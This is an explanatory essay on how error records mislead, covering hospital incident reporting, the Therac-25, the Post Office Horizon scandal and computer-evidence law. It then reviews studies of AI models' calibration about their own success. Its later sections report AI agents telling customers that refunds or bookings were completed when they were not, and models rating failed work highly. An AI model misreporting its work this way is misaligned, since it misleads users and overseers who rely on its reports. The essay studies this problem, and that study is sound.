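Sari, Sheldon and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital*, compared a review of notes with the reporting system for 1,006 admissions to an English hospital. Of the 324 incidents found, 270 appeared only in the notes, 21 only in the reporting system, and 33 in both. The reporting system had therefore captured 33 of the 303 incidents in the notes, or 11%.

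The incidents from the notes can serve as planted errors. The reporting system caught 11% of them (33 of 303) and 54 incidents in all, which suggests a true total of about 54 × 303/33, or nearly 500. Even that is probably too low, because conspicuous incidents are likely to appear in both the notes and the reports, while quiet ones are likely to be missing from both.

US hospitals did little better. The health department's inspector general concluded in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) that staff had reported about 14% of the harmful events that Medicare patients experienced. In most of the other cases, staff hadn't thought of the event as something to report.

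Detection rates differ between hospitals, so the hospital with the fewest reported errors isn't necessarily the safest. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Amy Edmondson (1996) compared medication errors across hospital nursing units. She expected to find fewer errors in the better-led teams, but their recorded rates were higher. She explained that members of these teams were more willing to talk about mistakes, so more errors came to light. She studied only eight units, so the evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the equation.

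The worst case is a hospital where reports fail to record a real danger. Mondaq's *Thirlwall Inquiry Report* summarises the findings of the public inquiry into the murders of babies at the Countess of Chester Hospital in 2015 and 2016. The inquiry found that staff did not record sudden deteriorations and graded deaths as less serious than they were, and that the board lacked the information it needed. The board would have been badly wrong to take the small number of serious reports as reassurance.

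NASA runs a confidential reporting scheme for pilots and air traffic controllers. It warns users of the database that reports are voluntary, and that a count of them gives only a minimum for how often something happens. Any count of self-reported errors should be read the same way when nobody knows what share of errors is detected.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It could treat a patient with an electron beam, or fire a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam ran without the target, it struck the patient directly. An earlier model had separate hardware to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied largely on software.

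*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. It is the standard account, though it relies on public documents. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents, so information about how the manufacturer, AECL, developed the software is incomplete.

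In July 1985 the machine in Hamilton, Ontario, shut down a few seconds into a treatment. The console displayed an error code, "no dose" and "treatment pause", a type of stop the operator could end by pressing one key. She pressed it each time the machine stopped, until it had attempted the treatment five times. AECL later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with around 200 in a normal treatment.

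In March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, a radiation therapy machine's console displayed "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered only 6 of the 202 units requested. The operator took this for an underdose and resumed the treatment. The patient had already received a huge overdose, and the beam hit him again. He died five months later. The reading was probably low because the intense beam overwhelmed the detectors that measured the dose, which would mean that the machine's self-monitoring failed in the condition it most needed to detect.

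The console displayed an error code each time, but the only explanation the Tyler staff had for number 54 was "dose input 2". An AECL technician later testified that this meant a dose either too high or too low. Such codes were also routine, and operators had learned to carry on. A therapist at another clinic recalled about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Because the codes appeared so often for harmless reasons, they gave operators little more warning than no alarm would have.

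The claim never to have erred came from AECL, not from any of these displays. After the first accident, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could deliver a concentrated electron beam by mistake, and AECL's engineers told him it could not. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a switch that sensed the turntable's position, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. It changed the design and announced that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000.

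In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn. AECL wrote to the hospital in February that the damage "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25". One reason it gave was that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere. After the Tyler accident, AECL told the physicist at that hospital that it knew of no overdoses by the machine, although it had already dealt with the accident in Hamilton.

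AECL cited its clean record to explain away new accidents, but the record had stayed clean because AECL explained away the earlier ones too. A hospital told that there were "no other cases" could easily take that as evidence about the machine, when it mainly reflected how AECL classified complaints.

The discovery also came from outside AECL. After a second overdose in Tyler in April 1986, the hospital's physicist and the operator worked at the console until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. It appeared when the operator corrected the treatment settings within the roughly eight seconds that the machine took to set its magnets. AECL's engineers could reproduce the fault only after the physicist told them that the corrections had to be quick. The last accident, in Yakima in January 1987, had a different cause. A software counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program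 then skipped a check on the turntable's position.

Leveson and Turner accept that operator error played a part in some overdoses but attribute them mainly to the software and to AECL's development practices. *The Therac-25 Incidents* adds that the first safety analysis left out the software, although safety depended almost entirely on it. That analysis therefore could not have found any software errors, and when problems began, investigators looked only at the hardware.

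AECL's software had worked tens of thousands of times before the first overdose, but that record was weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 30,000 treatments without an overdose would still be consistent with a rate as high as one in 10,000. Hospitals had eleven of the machines. If each treated 25 patients a day on 250 days a year (invented figures), that rate would mean about seven overdoses in nearly 69,000 treatments a year.

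Leveson and Turner consider the Therac-25 unusual because most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as omissions or conditions that nobody planned for, rather than from coding mistakes. This weakens self-monitoring, because a monitor built to the same requirements will have the same omissions. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that many hardware engineers still had great confidence in software, and that software often controlled the remaining hardware backups.

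### The Post Office and Horizon

Britain's Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Sub-postmasters, who run most branches as independent businesses, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. The sub-postmaster then counted what was there, and if the count was lower, Horizon displayed a shortfall.

A shortfall is a difference between two figures and doesn't by itself show which one is wrong. Theft, a mistyped deposit or a software bug can each leave a branch £3,000 short on the screen. The Post Office chose to blame sub-postmasters. It required them to make up the money and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports more than 700 wrongful convictions between 2000 and 2015. Lloyd, in *Post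 Office scandal*, puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000.

Throughout this time the Post Office called Horizon "robust". Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, and 554 others sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times (High Court, 2019). He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. He judged the original version, which branches used until 2010, "not remotely robust", and compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was robust to "maintaining that the earth is flat".

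*Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019), an appendix to the judgment, lists Horizon's faults and the years in which they affected branches. One is named after Dalmellington, a Scottish branch where the screen froze in 2015 during an £8,000 cash transfer. The sub-postmaster pressed the key again, Horizon recorded the transfer four times, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. When Fujitsu searched for the same pattern, it found 112 cases going back five years. Many had been corrected individually as ordinary discrepancies, without anyone identifying the bug.

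Such bugs were rarely detected, partly because the sub-postmasters who had to detect them saw only the final figure and had no access to the code or to Fujitsu's internal logs. Many who rang the helpline later testified that staff told them nobody else was having these problems. This claim of a clean record counted as evidence against each caller's complaint, and the Post Office blamed the caller. AI systems that blame users for a failure can produce the same effect on a smaller scale.

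According to Solicitors Journal, evidence to the public inquiry showed that the Post Office knew of bugs that a sub-postmaster couldn't see and didn't disclose them to the people it prosecuted. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the inquiry, concluded in the first volume of its report in July 2025 that employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, more than 14,000 claimants had received over £1.7 billion by 30 September 2026.

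Horizon and the Therac-25 show how a clean record can last for years while errors continue. In both cases, the people who kept the record had a strong interest in keeping it clean. Both systems are famous because the claims made for them turned out to be false, so they can't show how often such claims are false in general.

### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. If a defendant can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on it has to prove that it worked.

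Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the party relying on a computer's output to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the result. In 1997 the Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms, advised Parliament to repeal the section without a replacement, and Parliament did so in 1999. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office had argued for the change. The Post Office's prosecutions based on Horizon began in 2000, the year the repeal took effect.

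The barrister Paul Marshall, whose criticism the journal sets out, thinks the Law Commission was wrong to assume that most computer errors are apparent to the operator and that most result from what the operator typed in. If operators did notice most errors, a sub-postmaster's failure to point to a bug would be good evidence that there was none. But Horizon's operators could rarely see its bugs, so their failure to identify one showed very little.

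The presumption also places the burden on the defendant, who is least able to meet it. Rebutting the presumption requires evidence of a malfunction, and the error logs that might contain that evidence usually belong to the prosecutor or the software supplier.

In *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice blames the Post Office convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a different presumption would not have prevented. But a duty to show that Horizon worked would at least have forced the Post Office to produce something about its reliability, even though no rule of evidence can stop a determined liar. The ministry also accepts that changing the presumption could leave defendants better equipped to challenge computer evidence.

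The old section 69 was not much of a safeguard either. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working properly. A Post Office manager who, like the detective, had seen no errors might sincerely have given the same assurance about Horizon.

The other objection is that prosecutors use computer evidence in most kinds of case, so proving that every device worked would slow the courts down. The ministry therefore proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and to leave out material that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages and photographs. It put breathalyser readouts in the second group, which is harder to defend because a breathalyser calculates its result from a sensor. A better reason to treat breathalysers leniently would be that they do one narrow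 job and someone outside the police can check their calibration. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement, suggested three levels of scrutiny in its response to the ministry, with regulated devices that follow fixed rules at the lowest. That comes closer to the real difference, which is how much anyone knows about the machine's errors.

The ministry's consultation closed in April 2025, and in September 2026 the ministry was still promising on its web page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in the House of Lords to bring back section 69 (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Her revised proposal in March would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

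She withdrew it on 10 March. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House that after meeting the minister he believed she meant to deal with the matter through the Criminal Procedure Rules. According to Hansard, he also cited a letter from the minister on other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany expects systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence. He observed that their criminal courts still function. He also asked whether the civil courts would get new rules, which was a fair question because the Post Office pursued some sub-postmasters for debts.

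The rules have changed since then, but apparently not on this point. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which mostly took effect on 5 October 2026, leave the part on hearsay evidence unchanged. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee may also lack the power to change this through rules. In June it agreed that it could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. The presumption about computers is also common law. It still appears to be in force, so a defendant who says that the software was wrong must still find some evidence of an error before the prosecution has to show that the software worked.

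## How well AI systems predict their own success

People who give a job to an AI system seldom have a record of its errors on similar jobs. The easiest substitute is to ask the system how likely it is to succeed. Researchers have asked dozens of models this question about tasks ranging from short programming exercises to open problems in mathematics, and have compared the predictions with the results.

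### Forecasts before a short task

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* tested models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families on 1,140 Python tasks. The tasks come from BigCodeBench, a public set of exercises that a model can solve in a single reply. The prompt asking for a forecast encouraged caution by warning each model that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake", but every model still predicted more successes than it achieved.

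Most of the models did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail. The researchers ranked the models in each family by their average score on four capability tests. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with every step up the ranking, and discrimination seemed to improve. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend in either. The Claude models had more room to improve, because most of them discriminated worse than several of the Llama and GPT models.

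### Deciding which work to accept

In the study's second experiment, the models acted on their own forecasts by accepting or refusing contracts to write programs. Each model was offered nine contracts, one at a time, and saw the results of those it had accepted before deciding on the next. An accepted contract paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for a wrong one. The researchers drew the contracts in equal proportions from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, so a model would break even on average by accepting every contract or by refusing every one. A model with perfect foresight would average 50 cents per contract offered.

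GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many contracts it accepted as its failures mounted, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profit had risen. It had not become better at spotting the contracts it would fail, but being more selective let it use the ability it had from the start. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned more with experience. Claude Opus 4, which should have been stronger, did worse than all the Sonnets.

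After eight rounds in which half of the contracts were beyond their abilities, all the models still put their average chance of success above 50%, so none had fully corrected its overconfidence. Each model tended to accept a contract when its stated chance of success passed a certain threshold. The study takes this as a sign that stated confidence reflects whatever guides a model's choices. But each model wrote its percentage just before its decision, in the same reply, and may have chosen the decision to match the number, which weakens that evidence.

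### A hundred software repairs

Kaddour and colleagues tested forecasts on longer tasks. They drew 100 at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems whose fixes average 107 lines of code across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks and estimated their chances of success before, during and after the work.

Each estimate came from a separate instance of the model that did the repair. Depending on the stage, this instance could read the code, a partial record of the work or the finished patch. This design let the researchers vary what the estimator saw while keeping its ability the same. However, the results show how a model judges another instance's work, which may differ from how it judges its own. *AgentTime* asked agents in the same session where they had done the work, and the older models it tested also scored themselves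 about 20 points too high.

| Model | Repairs that worked | Before the work | Three-quarters through | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

The last four columns give the average stated chance of success. Most of the figures for "before the work" and "after looking for bugs" were calculated by adding the reported overconfidence gap to the success rate, so they may be off by a percentage point.

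After attempting the repairs, all three models estimated their chance of success at more than twice the actual rate. Most errors were overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful repairs were below 30%. Gemini's forecasts before the work averaged 99%, so they could hardly distinguish harder tasks from easier ones.

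Seeing the finished patch did not help the models tell good repairs from bad ones. GPT's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.62 for forecasts made before the work and 0.58 for estimates made afterwards. Claude's fell from 0.64 to 0.55, and Gemini's from 0.53 to 0.51. The researchers suggest that a plausible patch distracts the estimator from how hard the task is. One task called for a new dark-mode setting in the browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the estimator gave a 45% chance of success and noted that the exact name of the setting might be impossible to know without an outside reference. After seeing the patch, the estimator judged the logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

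This result is uncertain because the 95% intervals are wide and none of the differences was statistically significant. GPT's interval ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's ran from 0.49 to 0.78 before and from 0.42 to 0.67 after. The researchers point out that all three models leaned the same way, but three independent results would all lean that way by chance one time in eight, and these are not independent, since they come from the same tasks. The earlier study's third experiment, described below, also found no general loss of discrimination, and four of its ten models discriminated significantly better after submitting their work than at their first step.

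### Confidence partway through

If forecasts became more accurate during the work, a supervisor could stop a task that was likely to fail. Kaddour and colleagues asked models to estimate their chance of success a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's. Claude's average estimate went from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below its actual success rate of 27%.

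The researchers call this "cold feet". Confidence fell by about as much on repairs that went on to succeed as on those that failed, and average confidence in the two groups stayed within five points throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly further on the successes (46 points, against 38 on the failures). A supervisor who stopped jobs whenever Claude's confidence dropped would have stopped good repairs as well as bad ones. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the other two.

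*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found, by contrast, that all the Claude Sonnet models in its third experiment grew more overconfident as they worked on a task. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The experiment gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier collection of software problems. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or reading a file, and estimated its chance of success after each one. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, so their discrimination improved at first. Their confidence then rose slowly on tasks they would fail, and their discrimination fell below its starting point.

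The difference between the two studies may come from who gave the estimate. An agent partway through a job is judging choices it has just made, while a fresh instance reads the unfinished record and sees all the work that remains. This is a guess, since the models and tasks also differed. In the experiment, some models could reason at length before replying, but they predicted their success no better than the others.

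### Asking for bugs

When Kaddour and colleagues told the estimator to look for bugs before it rated a finished repair, expected calibration error fell for all three models, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude and from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini. The longer review cost $0.52 a task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary one.

A reviewer told to look for bugs can catch a problem that an ordinary reviewer misses, as happened with a failed patch to the Open Library catalogue. The patch added one field to a list of fields that the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer found this consistent with the rest of the code and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs saw that a later function would leave the field out of the output, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

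On average, however, GPT's estimates fell by 11 or 12 points whether the repair was good or bad. When estimates average 73% but only 35% of attempts succeed, lowering every estimate by any moderate amount brings the average closer to the actual success rate. A user could get nearly the same benefit without the second review by subtracting 11 points from the ordinary estimate.

The rescaling that cut GPT's ECE to 0.01 was Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert stated confidence into the success rate observed at that confidence. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT's ordinary estimates contained so little information about any particular repair that an accurate conversion would put most of them close to 35%. The user learns how often the model succeeds overall, which a count of successes would also have shown.

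The bug search may also have helped Gemini and Claude distinguish failed repairs from successful ones. Both models' estimates fell further on failed repairs than on successful ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini). AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude. Neither difference was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 22 and 27 successful repairs.

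A second opinion from another company's model offered little protection against wrong predictions. In 87% of tasks, all three models agreed before the work on whether a repair would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug search, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Bias toward their own work does not explain the overconfidence. In a check on 25 tasks, Gemini rated GPT's patches higher than its own, and every average rating was still too high.

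Later work with agents had similar results. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tried three ways of asking for confidence, and agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rate under all of them. It concludes that the scores are useful for ranking tasks but need recalibration before they are read as probabilities. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read a finished data analysis and estimated how often a repeat, with slightly different but reasonable choices, would reach a more positive conclusion. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the repeats' results. The correlation was 0.18 where the data contained no real effect and a warning would have been most useful.

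### Whether stronger models predict better

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared a large open model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, on tasks that an agent performs by typing commands. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, and the researchers measured its actual success rate over 32 attempts at each task. On the easier of two benchmarks, the estimates were too high by an average of 13 points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder benchmark, each overestimate was two or three points larger.

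The stronger model was therefore less overconfident, but mainly because it succeeded more often. Adding each gap to the model's success rate gives its average forecast. On the easier benchmark, the three forecasts were about 86%, 77% and 80%, while actual success rates were 73%, 55% and 42%. The forecasts varied much less than the success rates. On one task involving a server with login tokens, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 each forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

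All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark, which shows some self-knowledge, but the forecasts fell by less than the models' actual success did. This pattern would make a model look overconfident on hard tasks and much better calibrated on easy ones.

### Factual questions

Results on factual questions fit this pattern. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of 2,500 very difficult questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Each model gives a confidence with each answer, and Scale AI publishes the model's calibration error. This measure is like ECE, but it squares the gap in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. When the exam came out, every model had a calibration error above 80% and answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly.

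An encyclopedia article on the exam, *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives Scale AI's figures as of 18 February 2026:

| Model | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% |

The three most accurate models have much smaller errors than any model had at the start, but their stated confidence may be no lower than that of the early models. A model that stated 90% confidence on every question would have an error of about 84 percentage points if it got 6% right and about 44 points if it got 46% right. Gemini's lead over Llama in accuracy is large enough to account for the whole difference between their errors.

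The exam also makes models look more overconfident than they would on questions chosen some other way, because its organisers accepted a question for review only if several leading models had failed it or had done no better than chance on a multiple-choice version. Suppose a model is right on exactly 70% of the questions where it states 70% confidence. If only the questions it missed are kept, its accuracy is zero but its stated confidence is still 70%. Newer models had no part in the filtering, but they probably share some weaknesses with the models that did. Wrong answers in the key also make models look more overconfident. According to the same encyclopedia article, the research group FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers could be incorrect, and the exam's own team partially replicated the finding.

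Claude Opus 4.6 looks almost well calibrated on a more ordinary set of 200 questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that it answered 76% correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.069. GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.067, and a human tester, who got 70.5% right, had an ECE of 0.053. The two benchmarks' calibration measures aren't identical, but that can't explain why Opus 4.6's error is 7 points here and 46 points on Humanity's Last Exam. The difficulty of the questions and the way people chose them matter far more.

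*ConfidenceBench* also contains the best sign that self-judgement can improve separately from ability. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 74.5% of questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.141. Its successor, Opus 4.6, halved that error but was barely more accurate. This agrees with the improving trend among Claude models in the BigCodeBench experiment.

### Models released since mid-2026

Tests of the newer models exist, but they are scattered over narrow tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, appears in enough of them to show how much the result depends on the work:

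| Task for GPT-5.6 Sol | Average stated confidence | Actually right |
|---|---|---|
| Matching three answers to the ages of their writers | 64% | 63% |
| Questions about documents | about 98% | about 82% |
| Open conjectures that it picked itself | 62% | 10% |

The first row comes from *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which gave models the same three answers in repeated sessions. This is effectively a single puzzle, so a close match may be luck. In the same test, GPT-4o, from 2024, stated 86% confidence and was right 25% of the time. The document questions come from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90% to 100% confidence in nearly all its answers. On those questions, Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the documents were clean and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

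For the most demanding test, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked the Ultra version of a frontier large language model to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or had no clear meaning, 87 remained. The model's estimates implied that it would settle about 54 of them. It settled 9, with proofs or counterexamples that a computer program checked. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by answering 50% every time.

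Part of this gap comes from how the problems on the list were selected. A forecaster's estimates are too high for some problems and too low for others. Keeping only the problems with high estimates keeps many of the overestimates and drops the underestimates, so even a forecaster with no overall bias would look overconfident on that list. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) avoided this by setting the problems itself. On 398 proofs in theoretical computer science, GPT-5.6 Sol's calibration error was 4% to 12%, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed, and an outside checker accepted 12% to 18% of its proofs. But the model gave its confidence while writing each proof, so its estimate could draw on how the argument was going, and the two results aren't directly comparable.

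The failures on the conjectures also have a simpler explanation. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly mistook a promising reduction for a full proof. It gave one problem about minimal surfaces a 90% chance of success because it could reduce the problem to a set of inequalities, but then failed to prove them.

The estimates were still somewhat useful for choosing which problems to work on. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71, but with only nine successes the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. Some of the nine were also settled by the same argument, so they were not fully independent. A mathematician could reasonably start with the problems the model rated highest, while expecting to fail on most of them.

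### When confidence is too low

Some recent models rate themselves too low. Fable 5 was right 94% of the time in the puzzle about writers' ages but stated 67% confidence. In *AgentTime*, Opus 5 also usually underrated itself, and gave itself 86% for runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that passed fewer than half of the official tests.

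In these cases the model was almost always right. A model that succeeds 97% of the time can overstate its success rate by at most three percentage points, but it can understate it by much more. The low self-ratings may therefore occur because the model's estimates change too little with difficulty, which also makes it look overconfident on hard tasks.

A model can fail at most of a task and still report its chances accurately. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) asked models to name the author of a piece of writing, which they usually could not do. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 16.9% of the time and on average stated a 14.9% chance of being right. GPT-6.1 Sol was right 10.9% of the time and stated 13.9%, and Gemini 4 Argon was right 14.8% of the time and stated 22.3%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right about 5% of the time but stated 43%. Opus 5.5's estimates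 also distinguished fairly well between authors it had recognised and those it had not, since it was right in 76% of the cases where it stated 25% or more. Accurate estimates are probably easier on this task because a text by an unfamiliar writer gives a clear sign that the model can't name the author, whereas a flawed software patch can look just like a good one.

A low calibration error on hard tasks can also mean very little. In *TCSAlgBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 had a calibration error of about 2%, and the checker accepted about 2% of its proofs. According to the benchmark's commentary, a model could get this result by giving every proof a confidence near zero, even if it couldn't tell which few were correct.

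Agents tend to overestimate how long their own work will take, whereas people tend to underestimate how long theirs will take. In *AgentTime*'s main experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 mostly forecast longer running times than they needed. An earlier trial suggests that such forecasts come from giving roughly the same figure for most tasks. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted about an hour and a half for most programs they had to rebuild. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes on average, so its forecasts were about four times too long. Opus 4.8 looked well calibrated, with an average forecast of 99 minutes and an average running time of 85, only because its runs happened to last about as long as its usual forecast.

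## When a system says the work is done and it is not

Unlike a stated 80% chance of success, a message that a refund has gone through gives the user no reason to expect failure, and it usually arrives just as the user stops paying attention. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline's AI agent that tells a customer it has updated her reservation and refunded $686 to her card, when the airline's database has no record of either. This is a false success, in which the agent claims to have completed a task but an outside check shows that it has not. If the agent admits that it could not do the task, the result is an honest failure.

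### Where the claim comes from

To issue a refund, an agent looks up the reservation and reads the fare rules. It then has to send a command that changes the database, and it should read the reply to see whether the change went through before it tells the customer.

The closing message is ordinary model output, though, and nothing in a typical setup stops the model from writing it when the command has returned an error or was never sent. By that point the conversation contains a request, a discussion of the fare and the customer's agreement. A confirmation often follows these in the text that models learn from.

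Sometimes an agent's design almost entirely determines what it reports. In AppWorld, a set of test tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps, an agent finishes a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Two of the four agent designs Advani studied wrote "success" in all 2,602 runs where they reported anything, so their reports showed only that the agent had stopped.

A tester can ignore the system's message that the work is done and compare the final database with the one the task should have produced. This is easy in a benchmark, because whoever wrote the task also recorded the correct result. An airline has no such record for a real customer. It can still search its ledger for a $686 refund to the customer's card, which would show whether the refund was issued but not whether the fare rules allowed it.

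### Failed runs that end with a claim of success

Advani collected 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents on simulated customers. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark had already graded each run by the final state of its database, and 1,730 had failed. Advani then sorted the failures by whether the agent's last message contained phrases such as "successfully" and "has been", or phrases such as "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human".

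| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of the failed runs. The paper's text gives the range for airline and retail as 44–52% in one place and 45–48% in another, but the difference is not important.

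False successes make up about 10% of all runs in the airline and retail domains and 0.4% in telecom. A customer would instead want to know the chance that a claim of completion is false. In airline and retail, that chance was about one in nine if every successful run also ended with such a claim, and higher if some did not.

A comparison between models can depend on whether false successes are counted as a share of all runs or as a share of failures. Suppose an old model fails 40 tasks in 100 and reports success on 16 of those, while a new one fails 10 and reports success on 8. False successes have fallen from 16% to 8% of all runs but risen from 40% to 80% of failures. The new model is the better one to use, though its reports reveal a smaller share of its failures.

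Advani found large differences between models on this second measure. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed runs, the two Claude models in roughly 30–35%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it replies. In the runs that Advani inspected, it used that reasoning to explain why the action should have worked and did not check whether it had.

The phrase search labels a run a false success if the run failed and the last message sounds like a confirmation, but it doesn't check whether the agent took the action the message describes. Suppose an agent refunds $245 against the airline's rules and tells the customer it has made the refund. The search would label this failed run a false success, even though the refund is in the database and the message is true. A human reader who saw the full runs confirmed 92 of 100 false-success labels, which suggests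 that the labels are mostly sound. But the reader's task was to classify how the agent closed the conversation, so the reader may have confirmed some wrong labels like this one.

### The telecom exception

In the airline and retail tests, only the agent could change the records. In the telecom test, the simulated customer also had some control and could check the result independently. If an agent wrongly says the customer's phone is working again, the customer may immediately tell it otherwise.

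This could explain why only 3% of telecom failures were false successes. Advani treats it as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain of this kind and it produced just 15 false successes. The tasks also differ, since much of the telecom work is troubleshooting a device, while the other domains deal with bookings, orders and refunds.

The phrase search may also have contributed to the difference. Several of its patterns mention refunds, bookings and cancellations, so it could have missed a claim such as "your data should work now" and put the run in the unclear group. This can't explain the whole difference, because even if every unclear telecom run were a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half the share in the other two domains.

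A tester could isolate the effect of the check by running the same airline tasks twice, once with a simulated customer who can see the booking and once with one who can't.

### Older agents in simulated apps

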